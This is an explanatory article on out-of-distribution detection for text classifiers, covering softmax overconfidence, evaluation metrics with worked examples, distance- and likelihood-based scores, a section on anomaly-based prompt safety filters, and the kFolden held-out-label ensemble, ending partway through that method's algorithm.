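# Out-of-distribution detection for text classifiers by holding out training labels

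## The problem and how detection is measured

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list, even when none of the labels fits. For example, a classifier that sorts news stories into world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology would also give a recipe for lentil soup one of these labels, possibly with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising such a text, so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the text to a person.

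Many detectors learn from out-of-distribution texts that their developers collected elsewhere. Other methods use only the classifier's own labelled training set. During training, they treat a known label as unknown and train the model to be uncertain about texts with that label. *kFolden* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea in an ensemble with one member for each label.

### Why the classifier always picks a label

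The last layer of a neural classifier produces one real number per label, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_k into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k))

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the k probabilities add up to one for any input, whether it is a news story, a recipe or random typing. If the recipe yields logits of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 2.5, the last for science and technology, softmax gives that label about 76%. Subtracting 5 from all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor exp(−5) cancels. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, so it discards their overall level, which might have shown that no label fitted well.

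Conditional probability leads to the same conclusion. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) points out that a softmax classifier estimates the probability of a label assuming that the text belongs to the training distribution. Suppose the probability that the recipe belongs to that distribution is only 0.1, and the probability that it both belongs and is a technology story is 0.09. The classifier then gives "technology" a probability of 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9, which is high even though the assumption is false.

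Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned its top label an average probability of 91%.

Adding a label for "other" covers only the kinds of "other" that a developer thought to collect, as Bendale and Boult (2015) observe in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. In *DOC*, Shu, Xu and Liu (2017) instead replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each label. These outputs need not add up to one, so all of them can be low at once, and the system rejects a text when every output falls below its label's threshold. An unfamiliar text can still produce a high output, because training only separated the known labels from one another.

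### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) text comes from the same source as the classifier's training data and has one of the same labels. OOD text comes from a different source or has a label absent from the training data. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) specifies that the training data here is the labelled dataset for the task. A recipe is therefore OOD for the news classifier even if the underlying language model was pretrained on thousands of recipes.

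Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide a text's features into semantic features, which vary with the label, and background features, whose distribution is the same for every label. Either kind can change. In film reviews labeled positive or negative, "best" is a semantic feature and "movie" is a background feature.

Under semantic shift, the text belongs to a class that was not in training, such as when a dialogue system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers. Under non-semantic shift, which Arora and colleagues call background shift and other authors call covariate shift, the class is known but the source, style or subtopic has changed. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews might receive book reviews, which use much the same words of praise, with "book" in place of "movie". Whether a shift is semantic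 depends on how broad the labels are. In an example from Li and colleagues, texts about real cars and texts about toy cars share the label "car", so moving from one to the other is a non-semantic shift. The same move would be a semantic shift if the two had separate labels and toy cars were missing from training.

It is not clear whether a detector should reject non-semantic shift at all. When Arora and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on sentences from film reviews, it reached 93.8% accuracy on further film sentences and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses. Rejecting the Yelp reviews would have discarded mostly correct answers. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, a change of dataset cut accuracy from 90.1% to 67.5%, so rejection looks sensible in that case. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most researchers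 take "out-of-distribution" to mean semantic shift and expect a classifier to handle non-semantic shift.

OOD text can closely resemble the training text (near-OOD) or be plainly different from it (far-OOD). For the four-topic classifier, a news report about a hospital is near-OOD if health was not one of its topics, and the soup recipe is far-OOD. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, trained on seven categories of HuffPost headlines. They used the remaining HuffPost categories and a collection of tweets on similar topics as near-OOD sets, and reviews of films, restaurants and hotels as far-OOD sets.

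Papers do not use terms such as "near-OOD" consistently, so a near-OOD result means little unless the reader knows which texts were tested. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) defines near-OOD as the same domain with no labels in common, which would include a HuffPost business story given to a classifier trained only on HuffPost politics and entertainment. *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (2023) includes exactly this test but calls it "same-domain shift", and reserves "near" for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) uses four grades, from "close" to "very far", the last of which is synthetic gibberish.

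### Unknown texts and likely errors

Suppose the news classifier receives a story about the sale of a football club. The label could be sports or business, and the classifier gives each about half the probability. The story is ID, so an OOD detector should accept it, but there is good reason to decline it if the goal is to avoid wrong answers.

That second goal is selective prediction, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough. In its classical form every text is ID and the only danger is an ordinary mistake. Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, add texts from new classes, so the model must abstain both on those and on its own likely errors, while staying accurate on the rest. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best possible rule for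 this combined task. Reject a text x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − max_y P_in(y|x)) + c_out · P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in

Here c_in is the penalty for rejecting an ID text, c_out is the penalty for accepting an OOD text, and 1 − c_in − c_out is the penalty for a wrong answer on an accepted ID text. P_in and P_out are the distributions of ID and OOD texts. The first term measures doubt about the label and is large for the football story. The second measures how much more probable the text is under P_out than under P_in and is large for the recipe. The rule reduces to classical selective prediction when c_out is zero and to pure OOD detection when c_in and c_out add up to one.

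In practice nobody knows P_out, because nobody has a sample of every input a deployed classifier will receive. The field's methods can be read as different substitutes for P_out.

Improving a classifier's OOD detection can make its errors harder to detect. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained two image classifiers, one of them on images with patches pasted in from other images. The classifier trained on patched images was slightly more accurate and better at detecting OOD images, but worse at ranking its correct answers above its errors. The paper proposes using two scores, each with its own threshold, one for unfamiliarity and one for likely error. In its image experiments, the extra score helped with far-OOD inputs but added little with near-OOD ones.

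### Scores, thresholds and measures

Nearly every detector has two parts, a score S(x) that measures how familiar the text looks and a threshold λ. The detector accepts the text if S(x) ≥ λ and rejects it otherwise. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier gives its top label. A common choice of λ accepts 95% of ID texts, and setting it requires no OOD text. For example, with 1,000 fresh ID texts ranked by score, λ goes just above the fiftieth-lowest score.

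Most measures judge the score across many thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random ID text scores as more familiar than a random OOD text. Guessing gives 50%. Take four ID texts with scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and four OOD texts with scores 0.85, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. They form 16 pairs of one ID and one OOD text. The ID texts at 0.95 and 0.90 each beat all four OOD texts. Those at 0.80 and 0.60 each beat three and lose to the 0.85. That makes 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14 correctly ordered pairs, and 14/16 is 87.5%. (A tie would count as half.)

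AUROC depends only on how a score orders the examples, so a score can have a good AUROC even if its values are misleading. Using MSP as the score, Baran and colleagues measured an AUROC of 74.2% on the unseen HuffPost categories and 96.6% on IMDB film reviews.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on which class is treated as positive. If ID is the positive class, precision is the share of accepted texts that are ID, and recall is the share of ID texts that the detector accepts. Lowering the threshold step by step traces the curve. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each step that adds a positive text. This gives 88.8% for the eight texts above. With OOD as the positive class, the same scores give 91.7%.

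AUPR also depends on the ratio of ID to OOD texts in the test set. If the example contained ten copies of each OOD text, AUROC would still be 87.5%, but AUPR with ID as positive would drop to 62.9%. Hendrycks and Gimpel left five of twenty newsgroup subjects out of training and reported an AUPR of 92% with ID as positive and 45% with OOD as positive. Random scores would have reached 84% and 16%, so the 45% is the larger gain over chance.

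A deployed detector has to use a single threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD texts it accepts when that threshold is set to accept 95% of ID texts. With only four ID texts, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.60. It also accepts one of the four OOD texts, the one scoring 0.85, so FPR95 is 25%. TNR@95TPR, the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate, is one minus FPR95, or 75%.

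The class that the 95% refers to varies between papers and needs checking in each one. Arora and colleagues report a similar-looking measure, FAR95, which is the share of ID texts rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD texts. In the example, the threshold for this must be above 0.85, which rejects two of the four ID texts. The same scores therefore give an error rate of 50% instead of 25%.

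A model can have a high AUROC but a poor FPR95. Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some HuffPost categories and tested whether it could detect examples from other categories. Its AUROC was 92.5%, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of examples from the training categories, it also accepted 46.5% of examples from the unseen ones.

Unlike these measures, AUAC, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, depends on whether the classifier labels ID texts correctly. Coverage is the share of texts that the model answers, starting with those it is most confident about. Xu and colleagues count every answer on a novel class as wrong, since no known label could be right. If the classifier labels all four ID texts in the example correctly, accuracy is 1/1, 2/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 4/6, 4/7 and 4/8 as coverage grows, an average of 74.4%. If it mislabels the text at 0.80, AUAC falls to 63.4%, while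 AUROC does not change. The maximum AUAC also depends on the test set, so scores are comparable only between methods tested on the same mixture of texts. When half the texts are OOD, as here, even a perfect classifier with a perfect ranking reaches only 81.7%.

### Where outside information can enter

A detector that "uses no external data" may still owe a good deal to text from elsewhere. Outside information can enter at four places.

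- Pretraining. Most text classifiers start from a language model or from word vectors that someone trained on a large general corpus. This matters for detection as well as for accuracy. Uppaal and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to tell newsgroup posts from sentence pairs in an inference dataset. Before any training on the posts it made the separation with an FPR95 of 0%; after the best of their fine-tuning procedures the figure was 24.8%.
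- Detector training. Developers can add outside texts to the training set and teach the model to respond to them with near-uniform probabilities, a technique with the name outlier exposure.
- Detector tuning. A detector may train on ID text alone and still have settings that its developers choose by trying them on OOD examples. ODIN, an image detector, originally had its settings tuned afresh for each OOD dataset in the test. Hsu and colleagues changed the procedure so that ID images suffice.
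- Text generation. Instead of collecting outside texts, Xu and colleagues had one large language model propose new labels and another write examples of them. No one gathered a new corpus, but what the generators produced came out of the corpora behind them.

When a held-out-label method is described as working "without external data", it means that no text from outside the classifier's labelled set is used to train the detector. The method may still use external data elsewhere, such as in pretraining or tuning, and each use needs to be stated separately. For example, Li and colleagues present kFolden as working without any external data, and its training objective uses only the labelled set. But their classifiers start from pretrained word vectors or pretrained language models. One variant also divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax, and they chose that constant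 on a validation set of OOD texts.

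## Scores taken from an ordinary classifier or language model

The simplest detectors use a model that has already been trained. They compute a familiarity score from the classifier's output, from its internal representation of the text, or from the probability that a language model gives the text. The classifier does not need retraining on unknown examples. Held-out-label methods require extra training, which is justified only if they improve on these scores. They can also be combined with the scores, as when Li and colleagues compute some of them from kFolden's output.

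### Confidence in the top label

The soup recipe's logits of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 2.5 gave it an MSP of 76%. Suppose a news story about a football club's debts has logits of −3.0 for world affairs, 1.9 for sports, 3.0 for business and −3.0 for science and technology. Its MSP is 75%, for business, and sports has nearly all the remaining probability. MSP therefore wrongly ranks the recipe as slightly more familiar than the news story.

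Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_k/T))

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. At T = 2 the recipe's top probability drops to 51% and the news story's to 60%, so the recipe now scores lower, as it should. The recipe's top probability falls more because three other labels each have a small share of the probability, and all three gain when the differences between logits shrink. The news story has only one other label with a substantial share.

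With only two labels, temperature scaling cannot change how the top probability ranks texts. That probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the gap between the two logits and T is the temperature, so a larger gap gives a higher probability at every temperature. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the ranking, so they stay the same.

The energy score uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards:

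S(x) = T · log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_k/T))

The energy is the negative of this quantity, so low energy indicates a familiar text. At T = 1 the recipe scores 2.77 and the news story 3.29, which is again the right order. Subtracting 5 from all the recipe's logits would leave its MSP at 76% but lower its energy score to −2.23. *VOLTA* (2026) points out that the two scores are closely related. The logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score at T = 1. For the recipe that is 2.50 − 2.77 = −0.27, and exp(−0.27) is 0.76. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes the largest logit alone, a still simpler score, among its baselines.

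The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it does not directly control the level of the logits, and it isn't obvious that this level should help. In practice, the benefit depends on the kind of shift. In experiments by Baran and colleagues, energy raised AUROC from 74.8% to 84.8% when a HuffPost headline classifier received tweets, and from 74.2% to 77.6% on unseen HuffPost categories. When a sentiment classifier received reviews from a different source, energy did slightly worse than MSP on all six pairs of datasets.

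Another approach is to look at how much the prediction varies. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step. If it stays on after training, the output changes from one pass to the next. A detector can run the text through the classifier M times and average the probabilities for each label:

S(x) = max_i (1/M) · (p_i⁽¹⁾(x) + … + p_i⁽ᴹ⁾(x))

An ordinary ensemble applies the same formula to the probabilities from M classifiers, each trained on all the labels with a different random seed. Suppose three classifiers each give their top label 80% and split the rest evenly among the other three labels. If all three have science and technology as their top label, its average is 80%. If their top labels all differ, each of those labels averages (80 + 6.7 + 6.7)/3, or about 31%. Averaging lowers confidence only where the members disagree, so if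 they all misclassify the recipe as science and technology, the ensemble is as confident as any one of them.

### Distance from the training texts

Just before its output layer, a classifier represents the text as a feature vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts that the model treats as similar have vectors close together, so a detector can measure how far a new text's vector is from those of the training texts.

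The Mahalanobis score starts by averaging the feature vectors of each class to get a centre μ_c. It also estimates a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a text with feature vector z, the squared distance is

MD(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

and the familiarity score is −MD(x). The inverse covariance makes a departure count for more in a direction where training texts hardly vary. Take two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. A text 2 units from the centre along the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1. A text 2 units away along the second has 4/0.25 = 16, although both are equally far away by ordinary distance.

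The Mahalanobis score assumes that the classes form roughly Gaussian clouds of the same shape. *MahaVar* (2026) describes two later refinements. Relative Mahalanobis distance also fits a single Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring labels, and compares the class distance with the distance to this overall Gaussian. It is meant to help with near-OOD inputs, since an unusual feature unrelated to class adds to both distances. The other first scales every feature vector to the same length, which makes the features fit the Gaussian assumption better.

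A nearest-neighbour score needs no such assumption. It uses the distance from the new text to the closest training texts, for example to the k-th closest. The drawback is that the detector has to store and search the training vectors. Baran and colleagues compared eight scores on a fine-tuned RoBERTa and got the best results from nearest neighbours and from ViM, which combines features with logits. On tweets, nearest neighbours reached an AUROC of 92.9%, against 84.8% for energy. On the unseen HuffPost categories the lead was smaller, 80.1% against 77.6%. A simple distance can also work well with larger models. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, a detector based on cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, beat the other detectors tested.

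None of the eight scores detected scrambled text well. Baran and colleagues made nonsense headlines from words drawn at random from the training categories. AUROC ranged from 50.6% to 67.6%, with nearest neighbours highest. The classifier seems to rely mostly on which words are present, so a detector that uses its features is also largely insensitive to word order.

The choice of features can matter as much as the choice of distance. Most detectors use features from only the last of a model's many layers. Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, computed three scores at each of a model's 12 layers and found that the last layer was rarely the best. The best layer also changed with the OOD dataset, so nobody could choose it in advance without OOD examples. They instead compute a score at every layer and fit a standard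 anomaly detector to the lists of scores from the training texts. The detector then tests whether a new text's list is unusual. Across more than 186 pairs of datasets, some with up to 150 classes, this did about as well as picking the best layer with hindsight.

Features can come from a pretrained model before or after fine-tuning, which is further training on the labelled task. Fine-tuning moves the features of texts with the same label closer together and those of texts with different labels further apart, which changes the distances these scores depend on.

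### The probability of the text

A language model predicts each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the likelihood of the whole text:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · … · p(x_n|x₁, …, x_{n−1})

A language model trained on news should give news a higher likelihood than recipes. But a text's likelihood is a product of token probabilities, each at most 1, so longer texts tend to have lower likelihoods whatever they are about. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested the likelihood from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using newsgroup posts as ID text and short sentences from film reviews as OOD text. The AUROC was 0.8%, because almost every film sentence had a higher likelihood than almost every newsgroup post.

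Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the tokens:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) · log p(x))

Low perplexity means the text was easy for the model to predict. It can be a misleading sign that text is in-distribution, because a plain sentence on an unfamiliar subject may be easier to predict than a familiar story full of names and figures.

Zhang and colleagues instead compare a fine-tuned language model with the base model it came from. Written so that a high score means familiar, their criterion is

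S(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

Suppose a short recipe has a log-likelihood of −40 under the base model and −52 under a model fine-tuned on news, while a longer news story has −90 and −70. By the fine-tuned score alone, the recipe would rank as more like news than the story, −52 against −70. Subtracting the base score from the fine-tuned score gives −12 for the recipe and +20 for the story, which ranks them correctly. Length and general difficulty affect both scores, so the subtraction largely cancels their effects.

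This score is also a practical substitute for the ratio P_out(x)/P_in(x) in the optimal rejection rule of Narasimhan and colleagues, with the base model approximating P_out and the fine-tuned model approximating P_in. Using the likelihood alone amounts to assuming that P_out is uniform, so that random typing is as probable as an English sentence. The base model is a better approximation because most real OOD texts are ordinary language. However, its estimate of P_out comes entirely from its pretraining corpus, so the score directly uses outside text even though the developer collects none.

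The ratio detected far-OOD text almost perfectly. With newsgroup posts as ID, Llama 2 reached an AUROC of 100.0% on each of three OOD datasets. Near-OOD results varied. On SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests from which two kinds were left out of training, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 99.3% and a Mahalanobis detector that used the class labels reached 97.8%. On CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of request, the ratio reached 91.7% and the Mahalanobis detector 98.2%. The ratio doesn't use labels, because the language model is trained only on the text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more when there are many different ones.

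The likelihood ratio also works less well when the OOD text is not ordinary language. On a collection of spam text messages, the plain likelihood reached 96.0% and the ratio only 86.6%. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so the base model also assigns their messages low probability, which reduces the difference between the two models. On the Enron emails, the ratio reached 99.1% and the plain likelihood 72.1%.

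Short questions are also difficult because they contain so little text. Zhang and colleagues tested a mathematics model on general-knowledge questions from the SQuAD dataset, and the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 21%, well below guessing. They also had the model write an answer, which is often an irrelevant calculation when the question is unfamiliar, and scored that. The ratio for the answer given the question reached 74%. For a legal model on the same questions, the same ratio reached only 39%, while the ratio for the answer alone reached 91%. Without OOD examples, someone deploying the method could not have been sure which version to use.

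### Two kinds of shift, two sets of winners

In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested all these families except the ratio between two language models on the same eight pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Four pairs have mainly non-semantic shift: the short film-review sentences of SST-2 against the long reviews of IMDB, toxic and harmless tweets against toxic and harmless Wikipedia comments, and the same two pairs with ID and OOD swapped. The other four have semantic shift, created by holding out some classes from two news datasets and two sets of requests to a dialogue system. The classifier was RoBERTa-base, with 110 million parameters, and the results are averages over five random seeds. The perplexity scores used a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the ID text.

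| Score | AUROC, non-semantic | AUROC, semantic | FPR95, non-semantic | FPR95, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.5 | 77.8 | 88.9 | 56.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 65.5 | 78.5 | 88.9 | 54.3 |
| Energy | 64.9 | 78.6 | 89.1 | 54.2 |
| Perplexity | 74.3 | 61.0 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned features | 72.3 | 88.5 | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned features | 72.6 | 89.5 | 81.0 | 32.8 |
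| Mahalanobis, pretrained features | 93.3 | 74.2 | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Nearest neighbours, pretrained features | 92.7 | 78.7 | 28.7 | 63.9 |

(All figures are percentages. Chen and colleagues call the error rate FAR95 but define it as FPR95.)

Whether the features come from before or after fine-tuning matters more here than the choice between Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, which makes little difference. Pretrained features do best at detecting a change of source, while fine-tuned features do best at detecting new classes. Temperature scaling necessarily gives the same results as MSP on the non-semantic pairs because those tasks have two labels.

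Averaging MSP over an ordinary ensemble of five separately trained classifiers reduced FPR95 from 56.9% to 48.8% on semantic shift, but only from 88.9% to 88.4% on non-semantic shift. Five passes with dropout gave 55.6% and 85.9%, respectively. The ensemble takes five times as much compute to train and run as one classifier, and on semantic shift it still did much worse than a single classifier with a Mahalanobis score. Chen and colleagues left kFolden out of this comparison because it does not apply to tasks with two labels.

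They attribute the trade-off to fine-tuning discarding information the task doesn't need. A classifier doesn't need a review's length to judge whether it is positive, but length alone would separate IMDB reviews, which average 230 tokens, from SST-2 sentences, which average 19. A pretrained model still encodes this kind of general information. After fine-tuning, a positive IMDB review sits close to the positive SST-2 sentences, and a distance score can no longer separate them. Fine-tuning makes new classes easier to detect, however. Texts from known and unknown classes overlap beforehand because they share a style and a subject area, and fine-tuning gathers the known classes into tight clusters that leave the unseen classes outside.

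Chen and colleagues tested this explanation with two probes, tasks that check what information a feature vector still contains. One task was to predict the length of the sentence, and the other was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. They ran both probes on versions of RoBERTa saved at successive points during fine-tuning on SST-2. As training went on, accuracy on sentiment tended to rise, while accuracy on both probes and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell.

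That is a correlation, so they also tested whether protecting the pretrained features would restore detection. The most effective method trained the output layer alone first and then the whole network. It reduced FPR95 on non-semantic shift from 81.0% to 60.3%, but raised it on semantic shift from 33.9% to 41.6%. The drop on non-semantic shift is consistent with the explanation, but 60.3% is still about twice the 29.9% obtained with the untouched pretrained features.

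Results were better with an extra training objective that pulls texts with the same label together and keeps texts with different labels at least a set margin apart. With it, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 85.5% on non-semantic shift and 87.5% on semantic shift. The objective changes how the classifier is trained, so this score can't be taken from an existing model as is.

GNOME, the combined score that Chen and colleagues propose, uses both sets of features. It computes one Mahalanobis distance on pretrained features and one on fine-tuned features, standardises each, and averages them:

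S(x) = −½ · [(MD_pre(x) − m_pre)/s_pre + (MD_ft(x) − m_ft)/s_ft]

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on ID validation texts. Standardising matters because the two distances can have very different scales. Suppose the pretrained distance averages 800 with a standard deviation of 100, and the fine-tuned distance averages 20 with a standard deviation of 5. A text with distances of 850 and 40 is half a standard deviation above the mean on the first and four above it on the second. A plain average would still give more weight to the first difference, because 50 is larger than 20.

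GNOME's FPR95 was 36.9% on non-semantic shift and 36.1% on semantic shift. Neither was the lowest for its type of shift, but GNOME had the lowest average, 36.5%, compared with 44.6% for the next best method, which uses the margin objective. However, GNOME requires a second pass through the original pretrained model.

The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. With pretrained features, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 0.01% when SST-2 was the ID set and 1.5% when IMDB was, but 44.4% and 73.7% on the two toxicity pairs. Much of the success on non-semantic shift therefore comes from film reviews that differ greatly in length. The results on semantic shift are just as uneven. With fine-tuned features, the same score had an FPR95 of 1.1% on one set of dialogue requests and 64.1% on the AG News articles.

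The size of the trade-off also varied with how the features were extracted and with model size, though its direction was the same in every case. These experiments took RoBERTa's feature vector from a special token at the start of the text. When Chen and colleagues instead averaged over all tokens in the first and last layers, the FPR95 of pretrained features on semantic shift fell from 70.7% to 47.5%, but the features did somewhat worse on non-semantic shift. With RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of the same model, the FPR95 of pretrained features on non-semantic shift was 58.7%, about double the figure for the smaller model.

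The results of Baran and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning need not destroy information about source as thoroughly as the averages in the table imply. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and moved between review datasets, and their nearest-neighbour score on fine-tuned features had AUROCs from 84.7% to 98.5% on six pairs. Chen and colleagues averaged 72.6% with the same kind of score, although half of their non-semantic pairs were the difficult toxicity datasets. Baran and colleagues did not test pretrained features, which might have done better still.

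### Detectors that look inside the average

A Mahalanobis score needs one vector per text, commonly the average of the text's token vectors. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) show in *AP-OOD* how averaging can erase the evidence that a text is OOD. Suppose each ID text has two tokens, one near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No ID token lies near an OOD token, yet both kinds of text average to about (0, 0).

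Their method starts by rewriting the Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions w₁, …, w_M:

d²(x) = Σ_j (w_jᵀ z̄ − w_jᵀ μ)²

Here z̄ is the average token vector of the text and μ is the average for the training set. AP-OOD replaces both plain averages with weighted ones, using different weights for each direction. A token's weight is proportional to exp(β · w_jᵀz), so tokens that point strongly along w_j count for more. The method learns the directions from ID text alone, but can also use outside examples if available. When β is zero, all tokens count equally and, given enough directions, the formula becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance again.

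The gains were large for a model that summarises BBC news articles. Averaged over four OOD datasets, FPR95 fell from 27.8% for the best earlier method to 4.7%. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which are also news, it fell from 74.2% to 12.9%. For an English-to-French translation model, the average fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%, so the detector still accepted most of the OOD sentences. Hofmann and colleagues also report a classification test, but on recordings of machines rather than text. With seven machines as known classes and eight as unknown, FPR95 fell from 36.4% for MSP to 22.4%. Averaging could also hide anomalies from a text classifier, but these experiments don't measure how much the method would help there.

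Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, score a text by how its active features change from one layer of a language model to the next. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder converts the model's internal activity into about 16,000 features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many correspond to recognisable topics, such as business acquisitions. The detector averages the features over the text, removes those that are active in almost any text, and keeps the ten strongest. It then counts how often feature i at one layer occurs with feature j at the next in the ID texts, to estimate the probability p(j|i). A new text's anomaly score is the average of −log p(j|i) over all its pairs of active features, so unusual transitions raise the score. The language model needs no fine-tuning and the ID texts need no labels.

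Shaheen and Mendelson tested this on Gemma 2, an open model from Google, in versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters. With newsgroup posts as ID text, the smaller model had an AUROC between 91.7% and 98.5% on four far-OOD datasets. The likelihood ratio of Zhang and colleagues, computed with the same model, reached at least 99.8% on all four.

Near-OOD performance varied much more. The smaller model reached 97.0% on SNIPS and 95.3% on ROSTD, a set of dialogue requests, but only 73.9% on CLINC150, where the larger model reached 83.6%. At a threshold that caught 95% of the OOD requests in CLINC150, the smaller model also rejected 83% of the legitimate ones. Shaheen and Mendelson think the autoencoder's features are too coarse to distinguish 150 narrow kinds of request, so different requests follow much the same path. On AG News, with one topic at a time as the known class, the smaller model's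 AUROC ranged from 88% to 98%, compared with 73% to 82% for the likelihood ratio.

Some of the errors on AG News are due more to overlap between the labels than to the detector. When the detector was trained on business stories, the technology stories it accepted most confidently were mostly about technology companies' earnings and sales. A reader might well have labeled those stories as business too.

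### Safety filtering as detection of the unusual

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies distance-based detection to language model safety. Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful prompts, so they may miss kinds of attack absent from their training data. This paper's detector learns from safe prompts only, about 40,000 of them, and flags anything too far from them.

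Three sentence-embedding models each convert the prompt into a vector. For each model, the detector computes four measures of how the prompt relates to the safe prompts, such as whether it falls within the neighbourhood of any safe prompt and how many of these neighbourhoods contain it. A standard one-class model, fitted to these twelve numbers for safe prompts, then produces the anomaly score. Two of the four measures use a neighbourhood whose size depends on the other prompts in the test batch, so a prompt's score can change from one batch to another.

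In a preliminary test, Ganguly and colleagues separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones by their distance from the average safe text. Ordinary distance gave an AUROC of 73.3%, while Mahalanobis distance, which takes covariance into account, gave 94.4%.

On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the full method reached an AUROC of 99.4%. At the threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts, it flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, while the best existing filter in the comparison flagged 51.7%. (Ganguly and colleagues call this rate FPR95, but their 95% refers to OOD texts.) On Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, the new method did worse than Google's Perspective API, flagging 17.2% of safe prompts compared with the API's 14.1%.

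These tests mix a shift in harmfulness with a shift in format. The safe prompts came from collections of chatbot instructions, while the harmful texts in several tests were tweets or online comments. A detector could do well by distinguishing instructions from other text, and it might then flag a friendly tweet as readily as an abusive one. The results on other datasets are consistent with this concern. On XSTest, whose short prompts resemble ordinary requests, the two versions of the method had an AUROC of 58.0% and 67.9%, against 84.2% for DuoGuard, a filter trained on harmful examples.

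One contrary result is the method's AUROC of 98% on attacks that disguise a harmful request as a student's question. These prompts deliberately imitate innocent ones, although the disguise itself may follow a recognisable pattern.

The hardest test used pairs of chatbot responses, one of which human raters had preferred. Ganguly and colleagues treated the preferred responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and every method they tried scored close to 50%. The two responses in a pair often differ by only a few words, and many preferred responses contain profanity. A detector trained on the preferred responses learns that profanity is typical, so profanity does not help it identify the rejected ones.

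## Training an ensemble with each label held out in turn

MSP, energy and the distance scores all use a classifier trained only on texts with known labels. kFolden also trains on stand-ins for unknown texts. For a task with k labels, it builds k sub-models, each with a different label held out. Each sub-model has no output for its held-out label, but it still trains on texts with that label and learns to spread its probability evenly over the other labels when it receives one.

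The name kFolden recalls k-fold cross-validation, in which developers split data at random into k parts and test on each in turn. kFolden splits by label instead, so k is the number of labels. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, connect the method with meta-learning because training simulates a situation the model will face later. Li and colleagues call the connection distant, since meta-learning mostly aims to learn a new task from few examples, and kFolden does not.

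### The algorithm

1. Create k sub-models. Sub-model i is a classifier with k − 1 outputs, one for every label except label i.
2. Train sub-model i on the whole labelled set. On texts with one of its k − 1 visible labels, use the ordinary classification loss. On texts with label i, penalise any departure from equal probabilities.
3. Run a new text through all k sub-models.
4. Insert a zero at position i in the output of sub-model i, so that every vector has k entries in the same order.
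5. Average the k vectors. The position of the largest entry is the predicted label, and its value is the familiarity score.
6. Reject the text if the score is below the threshold λ.

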